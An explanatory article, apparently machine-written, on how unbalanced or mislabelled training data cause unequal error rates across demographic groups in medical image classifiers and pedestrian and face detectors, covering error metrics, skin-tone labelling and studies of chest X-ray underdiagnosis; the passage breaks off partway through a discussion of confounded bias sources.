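# Dataset bias in medical and driving image classifiers and the unequal errors it causes

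## How an image classifier is trained and how its errors are counted for each group

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to a category. Hospitals use classifiers to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays or melanoma in photographs of the skin, and carmakers use related programs, called detectors, to find pedestrians in images from a vehicle's camera. These programs learn from examples. Developers collect many pictures labeled with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. How well the program works depends heavily on this collection, and most collections show some people, diseases and conditions more often than others, or label them more accurately. *Dataset bias* is a systematic difference between the images or labels a classifier learns from and the people and conditions it is later applied to.

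A classifier trained on unbalanced data can make more errors for some groups than for others. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante, 2022) cites a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, that was right for 73% of light-skinned subjects and 60.5% of dark-skinned ones after training on a badly unbalanced collection. In driving, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which detectors missed children roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Both examples compare subgroups, which are groups of people who share an attribute such as sex, age, race, skin tone or hospital, and for whom errors are counted separately.

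### From pixels to a decision

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes those numbers, $x$, and returns a score $s = f(x)$, usually between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the disease is more likely. In current systems $f$ is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each training image $x_i$ carries a label $y_i$, which is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the score lies from the label: the loss is close to zero for a sick patient who scores 0.99 and large for a sick patient who scores 0.01. Training changes the weights a little at a time so as to lower the average loss over all $n$ images,

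$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. If the images come from two groups, A and B, the same average splits into

$$L = \frac{n_A}{n}L_A + \frac{n_B}{n}L_B$$

and when B supplies a tenth of the images, a given improvement for A lowers the total nine times as much as the same improvement for B. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, spell out the consequence. Where no single rule the model can learn suits both groups, training settles on the rule that suits the majority. They add that being in the minority need not hurt. If disease looks the same in both groups, a model can learn from A's images most of what it needs for B.

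A network with enough weights can memorise its training images, so its results on them are a poor guide to how it will perform on new patients. Developers therefore divide the collection into a training set, which determines the weights, a validation set, which they use for choices such as when to stop training, and a test set, which they keep back for the final measurement. All images of one patient have to go in the same set, because two X-rays of the same chest look alike and a model could recognise in the test set what it had memorised in training. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) split their skin images into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 60:10:30 and kept all pictures of one identified lesion in the same set. Splitting the images does not correct errors that run through the whole collection. Petersen and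 colleagues point out that if doctors underdiagnosed a group in both the training and test labels, the test result will look fine.

The model flags a patient if the score $s$ is at least a threshold $t$. Lowering $t$ catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. A threshold of 0.5 is common, but developers can also use the validation set to choose one that catches, say, 95% of sick patients. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations from more than 70 experts on how to measure the performance of image analysis, describes this procedure in detail. The same threshold normally applies to every patient.

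### The error measures

Every patient then falls into one of four categories: true positive (TP, sick and flagged), false negative (FN, sick and not flagged), false positive (FP, healthy and flagged) or true negative (TN, healthy and not flagged). The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of sick patients the model does not flag. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags.

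$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN} \qquad\qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

Medical papers often give sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Some chest X-ray studies are easy to misread because the model predicts the label "no finding", so a positive means a healthy patient. A false positive is then a sick patient whom the model classified as healthy. In these studies, "underdiagnosis" means the rate of such false positives.

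Prevalence, the share of a group that has the condition, is in neither formula, but it affects how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Metrics reloaded* gives the example of a test that finds 10 of 11 sick people and wrongly flags 100 of 10,100 healthy ones. Both error rates are low, but only 10 of the 110 people flagged are sick. In a breast cancer screening programme, more than nine in ten of the resulting biopsies would be unnecessary.

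The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank patients, without reference to any threshold. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, showed that it equals the probability that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s_{\text{sick}} > s_{\text{healthy}}\big)$$

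with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. Two groups can have the same AUC and quite different errors. Suppose the healthy patients in group A score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the sick ones 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, while everybody in group B scores 0.2 higher than their counterpart in A. The AUC is 1 in both groups, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model flags none of A's healthy patients and two of B's three.

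Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals that record race. The AUC did not differ significantly between racial groups for any model at either hospital. The false-positive rate differed significantly in 107 of the models at one hospital, by a median of 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 at the other, by a median of 6. The lack of a significant difference in AUC does not prove that the AUCs were equal, but the contrast between the two measures is large.

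Calibration asks whether the scores can pass for probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(\text{sick} \mid s = p) = p$$

so that 20% of the patients who score 0.2 are in fact sick, and it is calibrated for a subgroup if this holds among that subgroup's patients. *Metrics reloaded* warns against reading such a score as one patient's true risk. A model that gave every patient a score equal to the prevalence would be perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone.

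The error gap, finally, is the difference between two subgroups in a stated error rate, in percentage points:

$$\text{error gap} = \text{miss rate}_B - \text{miss rate}_A$$

or the same subtraction for false-positive rates. Which rate to compare is a real choice, since some definitions of fairness exclude one another.

### A worked example

Among 10,000 hypothetical patients, 9,000 are in group A and 1,000 are in group B, and 10% of each group is sick. The model misses 90 of the 900 sick patients in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B.

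| | Patients | Sick | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Together | 10,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

The bottom row shows an overall miss rate of 12%, but a sick patient in group B is three times as likely to be missed as one in group A, a gap of 20 points. The overall rate is close to group A's because it is an average weighted by the number of sick people in each group (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%). If group B's miss rate doubled to 60%, the overall rate would rise only to 15%. A developer who halved the misses in group A and did nothing for group B could report a fall from 12% to 7.5%, while the gap widened to 25 points. The difference is even harder to see in accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. If this model never flagged a healthy patient, it would be right for 99% of group A and 97% of group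 B.

B's miss rate is also less certain than A's because it is based on 100 sick patients. The 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 40% for B and about 8% to 12% for A. If the test set had contained only ten sick patients from B and the classifier had missed three, the interval would have been roughly 11% to 60%.

### How a detector differs

A pedestrian detector has to find where people are as well as whether there are any. For each image it returns a list of rectangular boxes with a confidence score for each, and evaluators compare these with boxes that annotators have drawn around the people in the scene. The measure of fit between a predicted box $b$ and a true box $g$ is intersection over union (IoU),

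$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(b \cap g)}{\text{area}(b \cup g)}$$

and a pedestrian usually counts as found when it reaches 0.5. Take a true box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a predicted box of the same size that lies 10 pixels to one side. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives 0.6, and the pedestrian is found. At 15 pixels the IoU drops to 0.45 and the same pedestrian is a miss, although the detector evidently responded to something there. On a box only 20 pixels wide, a 10-pixel slip already gives 0.33, so small figures, whether children or distant adults, have less leeway. Some studies also average their results over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, a stricter test of position that *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a study of adaptive traffic signals, explains.

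Khoshkdahan and colleagues go through the detections from the most to the least confident and pair each with the true box it overlaps most. Unpaired true boxes are misses, and the miss rate is calculated with the same formula as for patients. False positives belong to no subgroup, because a box drawn around a lamp post, for example, contains no person whose age or sex could be recorded. The comparison between groups therefore has to rest on misses. True negatives can't be sensibly counted either, since a street scene contains countless places without a pedestrian. For this reason, *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which introduced a large collection of European street images, plots the miss rate against the number of false positives per image.

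A detector's miss rate depends heavily on its confidence threshold. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues on about 195,000 pedestrians, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the miss rate from 1.2% to 10.8% for the detector Cascade R-CNN and from 7.2% to 60.6% for ALFNet. A gap in miss rates between two groups of pedestrians therefore means little without the threshold used to measure it.

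### Race, sex and skin tone as recorded attributes

Computing a miss rate for group B requires knowing who belongs to it. For race, researchers mostly rely on hospital records, which are often wrong. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) reports that clerks sometimes guess from a patient's surname or face, and cites a survey at two New York clinics in which 33% and 22% of patients identified differently from their record. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared children's records with what their parents reported and found that race matched exactly in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the health system.

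Such errors tend to shrink a measured gap because they mix the groups. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which records correctly identified 70.9% of patients who called themselves Black and 98.8% of those who did not. If these rates applied to the 10,000 patients above, with B as the group that the records undercount, and misfiling were unrelated to the model's mistakes, the measured miss rates would be about 27% and 11%. The true gap of 20 points would be measured as about 17.

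Self-report is the usual standard of comparison, but its answers depend on the categories offered and how the form asks about them. Governments revise these categories, as the United States did in March 2024, and a patient who is both Black and Latino may answer differently depending on whether race and ethnicity are covered in one question or two. Because the categories are social, a gap in error rates between them identifies which group is badly served but not the physical cause. For sex, part of the difficulty is terminology. Ricci Lara and colleagues note that datasets tend to report either biological sex or gender, and seldom both.

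Skin tone is the least settled of the three. Most studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, which was created in 1975 to set doses for ultraviolet therapy. It sorts skin into six types by its reaction to sunlight, from I (burns easily) to VI (the darkest). *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked the scale in 47 patients against a colorimeter, which measures the skin's surface colour. The Fitzpatrick types grouped the measured colours less well than the newer ten-shade Monk scale did, and neither grouped them tightly. The paper concludes that the Fitzpatrick type "is not a proxy for skin tone".

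Many datasets have no skin type recorded by a clinic, only labels that someone assigned by looking at the picture. When Weir and colleagues had a crowd of online annotators label close-up images of skin lesions, the labels matched the clinic's type 55.8% of the time, ranging from 36.1% for type IV to 79.6% for type VI. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025), three annotators rated facial images of 90 hospital patients. They largely agreed on who was darker than whom but much less on the type, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. They also tended towards the middle of the scale, whereas patients placed themselves nearer the ends. The patients rated themselves without a mirror, so the annotators don't account for all of that difference. Even so, comparisons between the lightest and darkest types are more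 reliable than comparisons between neighbouring types. Researchers usually can't ask pedestrians in street footage for their skin type, so they have only perceived labels.

### Routes from data to unequal error

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a study of why medical classifiers fail on particular patients, lists several causes that can also act together. The dataset may contain too few images of a group for the model to learn how disease looks in that group. The labels may be wrong more often for one group, or wrong in one direction, as when doctors have long underdiagnosed a condition in women. Prevalence may also differ between groups, and a model that can tell the groups apart may then give higher scores to everyone in the group where the disease is more common. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) treats differences in prevalence, labelling and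 appearance as separate causal mechanisms. A model may also rely on a shortcut, an image feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease, such as the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Finally, some people are harder to see in the images, as when breast tissue obscures part of a frontal chest X-ray or a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, and adding more images of the same kind does not recover the missing detail.

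## Groups with too few training images

When a collection contains few images of a group, that group carries little weight in the average loss, so training may give up accuracy on it for small gains on other groups. The classifier also has few examples of how disease looks in that group, so what it learns about the group is less certain.

### Low weight and estimation error

Suppose that group A supplies 90% of the training images and group B 10%, and that training can choose a model that is right one percentage point more often in A and eight points less often in B. The overall accuracy changes by

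$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 8 = 0.9 - 0.8 = +0.1$$

so training prefers that model. With equal shares the same exchange would cost 3.5 points overall, and training would reject it. A large network can often learn separate patterns for the two groups, and B's low weight then does less damage.

Estimation error is a matter of sample size. Imagine that 30% of melanomas in both groups show a certain colour pattern, and that someone tries to learn this share from the images. The standard error of a share $p$ estimated from $n$ images is

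$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The estimate will usually be within 3 percentage points of the true share for A, with 900 melanomas, and within 9 points for B, with 100. A neural network's weights depend on the same limited sample, although the network doesn't calculate such shares one by one.

A group's weight in training depends on its share of the collection, while its estimation error depends on its number of images. If a hospital makes its collection ten times larger without changing the shares, B's weight stays the same and its estimation error falls by about two thirds. Counting every image from B nine times gives B the same weight as A but adds no information about B. New images from B increase its weight and reduce its estimation error, so developers look for more patients or, failing that, generate synthetic images.

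### Changing the share of women in the training set

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of scarcity directly by training the same network repeatedly and changing only the proportion of women in the training data. They used the NIH collection, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, in which 56.5% of the images show men. Their network gives a separate score for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, hernia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They trained it on sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% women, kept the number of cases of each disease the same for both sexes, and calculated the AUC separately for male and female test patients. Each split contained 48,568 images, and they repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

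Models trained only on X-rays of men had a lower AUC for women than models trained only on X-rays of women, and the reverse held for men. When one sex made up 25% of the training set, its average AUC across all diseases was lower than with an even split, and the difference was statistically significant. The same tendency appeared with two other network designs and in a second dataset, CheXpert, which has 224,316 X-rays.

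Classifiers trained on equal numbers of women and men performed about as well on female patients as classifiers trained only on women, although their training sets contained half as many women. The test detected no difference between the two, but it did detect worse performance on female patients when three quarters of the women in the training set were replaced with men. The result for the even split would make sense if most signs of lung disease look alike in both sexes.

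The size of the effect varies by task. *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* describes a similar experiment that changed the proportion of men among COVID-19 patients in eleven steps, from none to all. Sex made only a slight difference to how well the models told COVID-19 patients from healthy people.

### Skin type in dermatology collections

Collections of skin images are much more unbalanced, and most lack the skin-type labels needed to measure the imbalance. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, only 2.1% of images had such a label. Many models learn from HAM10000, which contains 10,015 images taken through a dermatologist's magnifying lens, or from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification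 of pigmented skin lesions*, a review from July 2026, still describes Fitzpatrick types IV to VI as significantly underrepresented in both.

Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, had annotators label the skin type in 16,577 photographs of 114 conditions from two online atlases. The dataset, Fitzpatrick 17k, has 7,755 images of types I and II and 2,168 of types V and VI, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The shortage is worse within single diseases. Of the 114 conditions, 25 have no images of type VI skin, and only about 60 of the 2,263 images of malignant lesions show type VI skin.

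Groh and colleagues then trained a network on two neighbouring skin types at a time and tested it on the other four. The table shows the percentage of images for which the network chose the right condition from 114 options. Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. For the bottom row, they trained the network on randomly selected images of all skin types.

| Training images | Number | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
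|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types I–II | 7,755 | – | – | 15.9 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| Types III–IV | 6,089 | 10.0 | 13.0 | – | – | 21.1 | 12.1 |
| Types V–VI | 2,168 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 12.9 | – | – |
| All types | 12,751 | 15.8 | 16.9 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 28.9 | 15.5 |

In the first three rows, accuracy falls with distance from the skin types in the training set. The third row is low throughout partly because the training set was so small. Scarcity alone doesn't explain the bottom row, where the network trained on all types did best on type V, which has roughly half as many images as type I. This is probably because the images of different skin types show different diseases. Accuracy in this test ranged from 0% for some conditions to 93.3% for one, so the network will seem to work well for a group whose images happen to show easily recognised conditions. A fair comparison between skin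 types needs images of the same diseases for each type.

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a dataset of 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics had biopsied, so the diagnosis comes from tissue examined under a microscope. For each lesion on dark skin (type V or VI), the researchers looked for one on light skin (type I or II) with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, photographed in the same three-year period. They accepted a similar diagnosis when they found no exact match. This gave 207 images of dark skin, 48 of them malignant, and 208 of light skin, 49 malignant. The other 241 images show types III and IV and are unmatched.

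They tested three existing models that classify lesions as benign or malignant. ModelDerm is available online, DeepDerm was developed using the same method as a well-known earlier classifier, and the third model was trained on HAM10000. The table shows the AUC on each model's original test data, on DDI, and on DDI after fine-tuning, which here means further training on DDI images.

| Model | Original test | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin | Fine-tuned, light | Fine-tuned, dark |
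|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

All three models did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm did no better than chance. But most of the drop from the original results was already present on light skin. The HAM10000 model's score fell by 0.20 on light skin and was a further 0.15 lower on dark skin. DDI contains rare diseases and ambiguous lesions, and its pictures were mostly taken with smartphones, whereas this model was trained only on images taken through a magnifying lens.

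With about 50 cancers per group, the AUCs are also imprecise. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives 95% confidence intervals for light and dark skin that overlap in all three models. The miss rates differ more clearly. At the thresholds that had worked best on the models' original data, ModelDerm missed 59% of cancers on light skin and 88% on dark skin, and DeepDerm missed 31% and 77%. Both differences are statistically significant. The HAM10000 model called most lesions benign whatever the skin type, so its miss rates are of little use for comparing the two groups.

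Fine-tuning removed the gap in both models whose weights the researchers had. They also retrained DeepDerm on its old data with three methods meant to protect badly served groups, but differences of 0.12 to 0.16 in AUC remained. This was a weak test because the old data had no skin-type labels, so the methods had to use each image's source instead. Still, the contrast suggests that DeepDerm lacked information about dark skin that giving existing images more weight could not supply. Fine-tuning also trained the models on the clinics' photographs and on rarer diseases, so its success can't be credited to skin tone alone.

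### Newer models

In a December 2025 meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, the pooled AUC was 0.07 lower for darker skin than for lighter skin. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that diseases missing from the training data matter more than missing skin tones. They compared a network trained on skin cancer images with three newer foundation models, which are large models that developers pretrain on broad collections and then adapt. DermLIP and MONET had learned from dermatology images and text, and DINOv3 from ordinary photographs. They left all four networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on their outputs.

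The cancer model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for each category, was 0.62 on images like those it was trained on. It was 0.21 on SCIN, which has diverse skin tones but mostly shows rashes, infections and other conditions absent from cancer data. DermLIP scored 0.36 on SCIN. On DDI, scores for the best and worst skin-type groups differed by only 0.10 to 0.18, and the order of the groups varied by model. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest.

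These results fit the large drop on light skin in Daneshjou and colleagues' test, but they are weaker evidence that skin tone matters little. The simple classifier was trained on part of DDI, in which light and dark skin are about equally common, so it resembles the fine-tuned models more than the original ones. The test also had only 55 to 77 images per skin-type group. The gap is the best group's score minus the worst group's, so it can't fall below zero even if all the differences are noise. The study does establish that a shortage of disease types can do great harm by itself. A clinic whose patients have darker skin and mostly eczema or fungal infections may face both shortages at once.

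In pathology, models read digitised slides of tissue, and the large public collections come mostly from white patients. Vaidya, Chen and Williamson (2024), in *CPATH demographics*, the published code for their article on demographic bias in misdiagnosis, compare results for white, Asian and Black patients. One task is to predict from a slide whether a brain tumour has a mutation in the IDH1 gene. They paired three networks, which turn small patches of a slide into numbers, with three methods of merging the patches into one answer. The models did worse for Black than for white patients, and the networks with broader pretraining reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. CLP, a trade magazine for clinical laboratories, reported that a later Harvard study of four major pathology models also found unequal performance by race, gender and age.

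Broad pretraining has not removed the gaps in chest X-rays either. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a foundation model on 48 findings in PadChest, a collection from another country. Underdiagnosis rates differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and the largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. For 45 findings, the rates differed by more than 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Some findings had only slightly more than 100 images in total, so the most extreme values may be unreliable. The comparison also does not show whether a shortage of training images caused the gaps, because it did not vary the training set.

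### Gaps that remain with balanced data

If scarcity alone explained the gap, training on equal numbers of men and women would produce equal performance. Larrazabal and colleagues showed that classifiers do better on women when the training set contains more women, but this doesn't establish that they do as well on women as on men. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) compared performance on the two sexes in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They used the same two collections as Larrazabal and colleagues but took only one X-ray per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred and could dominate the training. They trained with 0%, 50% and 100% women, in ten different splits, and always tested on equal numbers of men and women.

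For pneumothorax in the NIH collection, the AUC was higher for men at every ratio of men to women in the training set, even when that set contained only women. A shortage of women therefore cannot explain the gap. In CheXpert, the AUC was higher for women, and a fixed difference in anatomy should not favor men in one collection and women in the other. Weng and colleagues also tested models trained on each collection with images from the other. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from NIH, regardless of where the training images came from. This suggests that the cause is something in the NIH test images or their labels.

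They could not identify the cause, but suggest it may be label errors, recording quality or other differences between the patients. The models may also use chest drains as a shortcut. *Slicing Through Bias* shows that, in both collections, models were more likely to call an X-ray negative for pneumothorax if it had no drain. If a smaller share of women than men with pneumothorax in a hospital's images already had a drain, the model would miss a larger share of the women there, regardless of how many women were in its training data.

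The main alternative explanation is that some groups' images are harder to read. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast shadows make chest X-rays harder for human radiologists to read too, and that dense breast tissue may make cancer harder to see on a mammogram. Weng and colleagues tested whether breast tissue explained the gap between the sexes by cutting off the lower two fifths of every X-ray. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. Breast tissue may still make individual X-rays harder to read, but it does not appear to be the main source of the gap in these two collections.

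A similar argument has been made about dark skin, and DDI offers some support for it. Three dermatologists, deciding by majority vote from the photographs alone, missed 28% of cancers on light skin and 41% on dark skin. Redness is harder to capture in photographs of dark skin, and dermatology textbooks show dark skin less often, so the gap could come from the photographs, the doctors' training or both. But the fine-tuned models did as well on dark skin as on light, and better than the dermatologists on dark skin, so the photographs must contain more usable information than the original models or the doctors extracted. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) adds another factor, the colour contrast between a lesion and the surrounding skin, which skin type alone does not capture. Models trained on ISIC images did better where this contrast was high, and fine-tuning narrowed that gap too.

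*Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports an advantage for women even though the training data were balanced by sex. An earlier study by Petersen and colleagues varied the sex ratio of the training scans for the same disease and found no clear advantage for the majority sex. Adding women to the training set tended to improve their neural network's performance on both sexes.

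### Leaving a group out altogether

Excluding a group from training is the most extreme form of scarcity. Street-scene collections show more light-skinned than dark-skinned pedestrians, but the closest controlled experiment concerns faces. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 images from a standard face-detection collection by perceived ethnicity and sex; about 71% are of white people. They trained versions of the detector YOLOv5 with one ethnic group missing, using the same number of training images each time. They tested every version on the same images, chosen so that blur, occlusion and similar difficulties were equally common in each group. The table gives the percentage of faces found, averaged over three training runs and over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.65.

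| Group left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Black | 91.1 | 83.5 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Indian | 90.8 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 89.4 |

Leaving out Black faces lowered their detection rate by 2 to 3 points compared with the other two versions. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did not lower theirs. Even in the versions trained on Black faces, the detector found them least often, at a rate 4 to 5 points below the average of the other groups. Excluding them widened that gap to 7.5 points, so exclusion accounts for less than half of it. White faces made up the large majority of the training images but did not have the highest detection rate.

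Black faces were still a small minority of the images when the detector did train on them, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The labels come from a single annotator, and with only three training runs, differences of a point or two could be noise. A parallel experiment on sex had similar results. Training without men lowered the detection rate for male faces from 73.0% to 71.1%, and training without women lowered the rate for female faces from 76.0% to 74.5%. Even when trained without women, the detector found women's faces slightly more often than men's.

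## Biased disease labels and a single decision threshold

Wrong labels can mislead a classifier even when its training set includes plenty of images of a group. Most large collections of chest X-rays carry labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. A 2021 study found that models trained on such labels more often classified sick patients as healthy if they were women, young, Black or Hispanic. Later tests found similar gaps, but researchers disagree about the cause. Biased labels could be responsible, as could using a single decision threshold for groups with different rates of disease.

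### Labels extracted from radiology reports

MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford, both rely on the CheXpert labeller, a program that applies hand-written rules to the text of each report and marks findings such as pneumonia as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe its typical mistakes. In one case, a patient with a fever had an X-ray to check for pneumonia, and the program recorded pneumonia even though the radiologist wrote that there was no sign of it. It also makes mistakes with phrases such as "cannot exclude effusion". Programs of this kind usually label a whole report, so an image can receive a label for something visible only in another image from the same visit. When two radiologists checked a sample of labels from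 both collections, they disagreed with a substantial share of them.

The label "no finding", which matters most for underdiagnosis, is not very reliable. Researchers usually measure a labeller's accuracy with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where a positive is here a report that the program labels "no finding". Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, cite earlier checks against radiologists in which the labeller's F1 for "no finding" was 0.77 on CheXpert and 0.54 on MIMIC-CXR. If the two kinds of error were equally frequent, a score of 0.54 would mean that only 54% of the "no finding" labels were right. Weng and colleagues also took their results on men and women as further evidence of widespread label errors in these databases.

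Such errors affect both training and testing, because the same program labels the images for both. Error rates can also differ by group. A radiologist may overlook a disease more often in some patients than in others, and the software may handle some reports worse than others.

### The 2021 underdiagnosis study

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained the same type of network on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and a 707,626-image combination of all three. They labelled an image "no finding" if the software marked no disease as positive. They counted uncertain marks as negative, so a patient whose report mentioned only a possible effusion went into the healthy group.

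The researchers measured underdiagnosis as the false-positive rate of "no finding", and overdiagnosis as the share of healthy patients whom the model classified as sick. For each model, they chose a single threshold for all patients to maximise F1. This score gives both errors the same weight, although underdiagnosis is usually worse in triage because it delays a sick patient's care.

The table shows which groups had the highest underdiagnosis rate in each collection.

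| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 371,858 | 223,648 | 112,120 | 707,626 |
| Sex | Women | Women | Men | Women |
| Age | 0–20 | 20–40 | Over 80 | 0–20 |
| Age, women only | 0–20 | 20–40 | 0–20 | 0–20 |

Only MIMIC-CXR had data on race and insurance. There, the rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients and for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had an even higher rate. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The hospital had recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so these comparisons leave out about 100,000 X-rays, mostly from people who had only been to the emergency department.

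In CheXpert, women's underdiagnosis rate was only slightly higher than men's, according to *Supplementary Materials for Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues). Age made a much larger difference. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had tested nearly identical models and calculated how often they correctly declared healthy patients healthy. This share differed between the best and worst age groups by 60 percentage points in CheXpert and by 44 in the combined data. It differed between racial groups in MIMIC-CXR by 12 points, the smallest racial gap for any of the 14 labels. These figures show the scale of the differences, but they describe errors among healthy patients and are not underdiagnosis rates. *CheXclusion* also compared the gaps with each group's share of the patients who had a given label, and found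 a significant correlation in only 6 of 33 comparisons, so a shortage of images doesn't explain most of the gaps.

In the NIH collection, unlike the other two, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. Chance may be one reason, since only about 1% of the NIH images show patients over 80. Differences between the collections could also matter. The NIH images come from a research hospital that admits patients only if they have an illness under study there, they were labelled with different software, and their "no finding" label rules out a different list of diseases. The study's 95% confidence intervals do not fully settle how much of the result is chance. They come from five training runs on one fixed split of the data, so they reflect variation between runs but not variation in which patients were assigned to the test set.

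Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. If the models were simply less accurate for these groups, both kinds of error should be more frequent. They concluded that the models were selectively labeling members of these groups as healthy, and warned that this could amplify existing bias in medical care. As an example, they cited research showing that doctors miss chronic obstructive pulmonary disease more often in Black patients than in white ones.

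One measure in the study favoured the apparently disadvantaged groups. Among patients whom the model classified as healthy, the share who were actually sick was lower for women than for men and lower for younger people than for older ones. A "no finding" result is therefore more reliable for a young woman than for an old man, even though the model is more likely to miss a young woman who is sick. The study attributes this to prevalence, because a smaller share of young people are sick to begin with.

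### The objection about mixed causes

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not show whether the models were fair, because the data probably mixed three problems. In a population shift, groups differ in size or in characteristics such as age. In a prevalence shift, diseases are more common in some groups than others. In an annotation shift, the same signs on an X-ray receive different labels depending on the patient's group, as when doctors systematically underdiagnose some patients.

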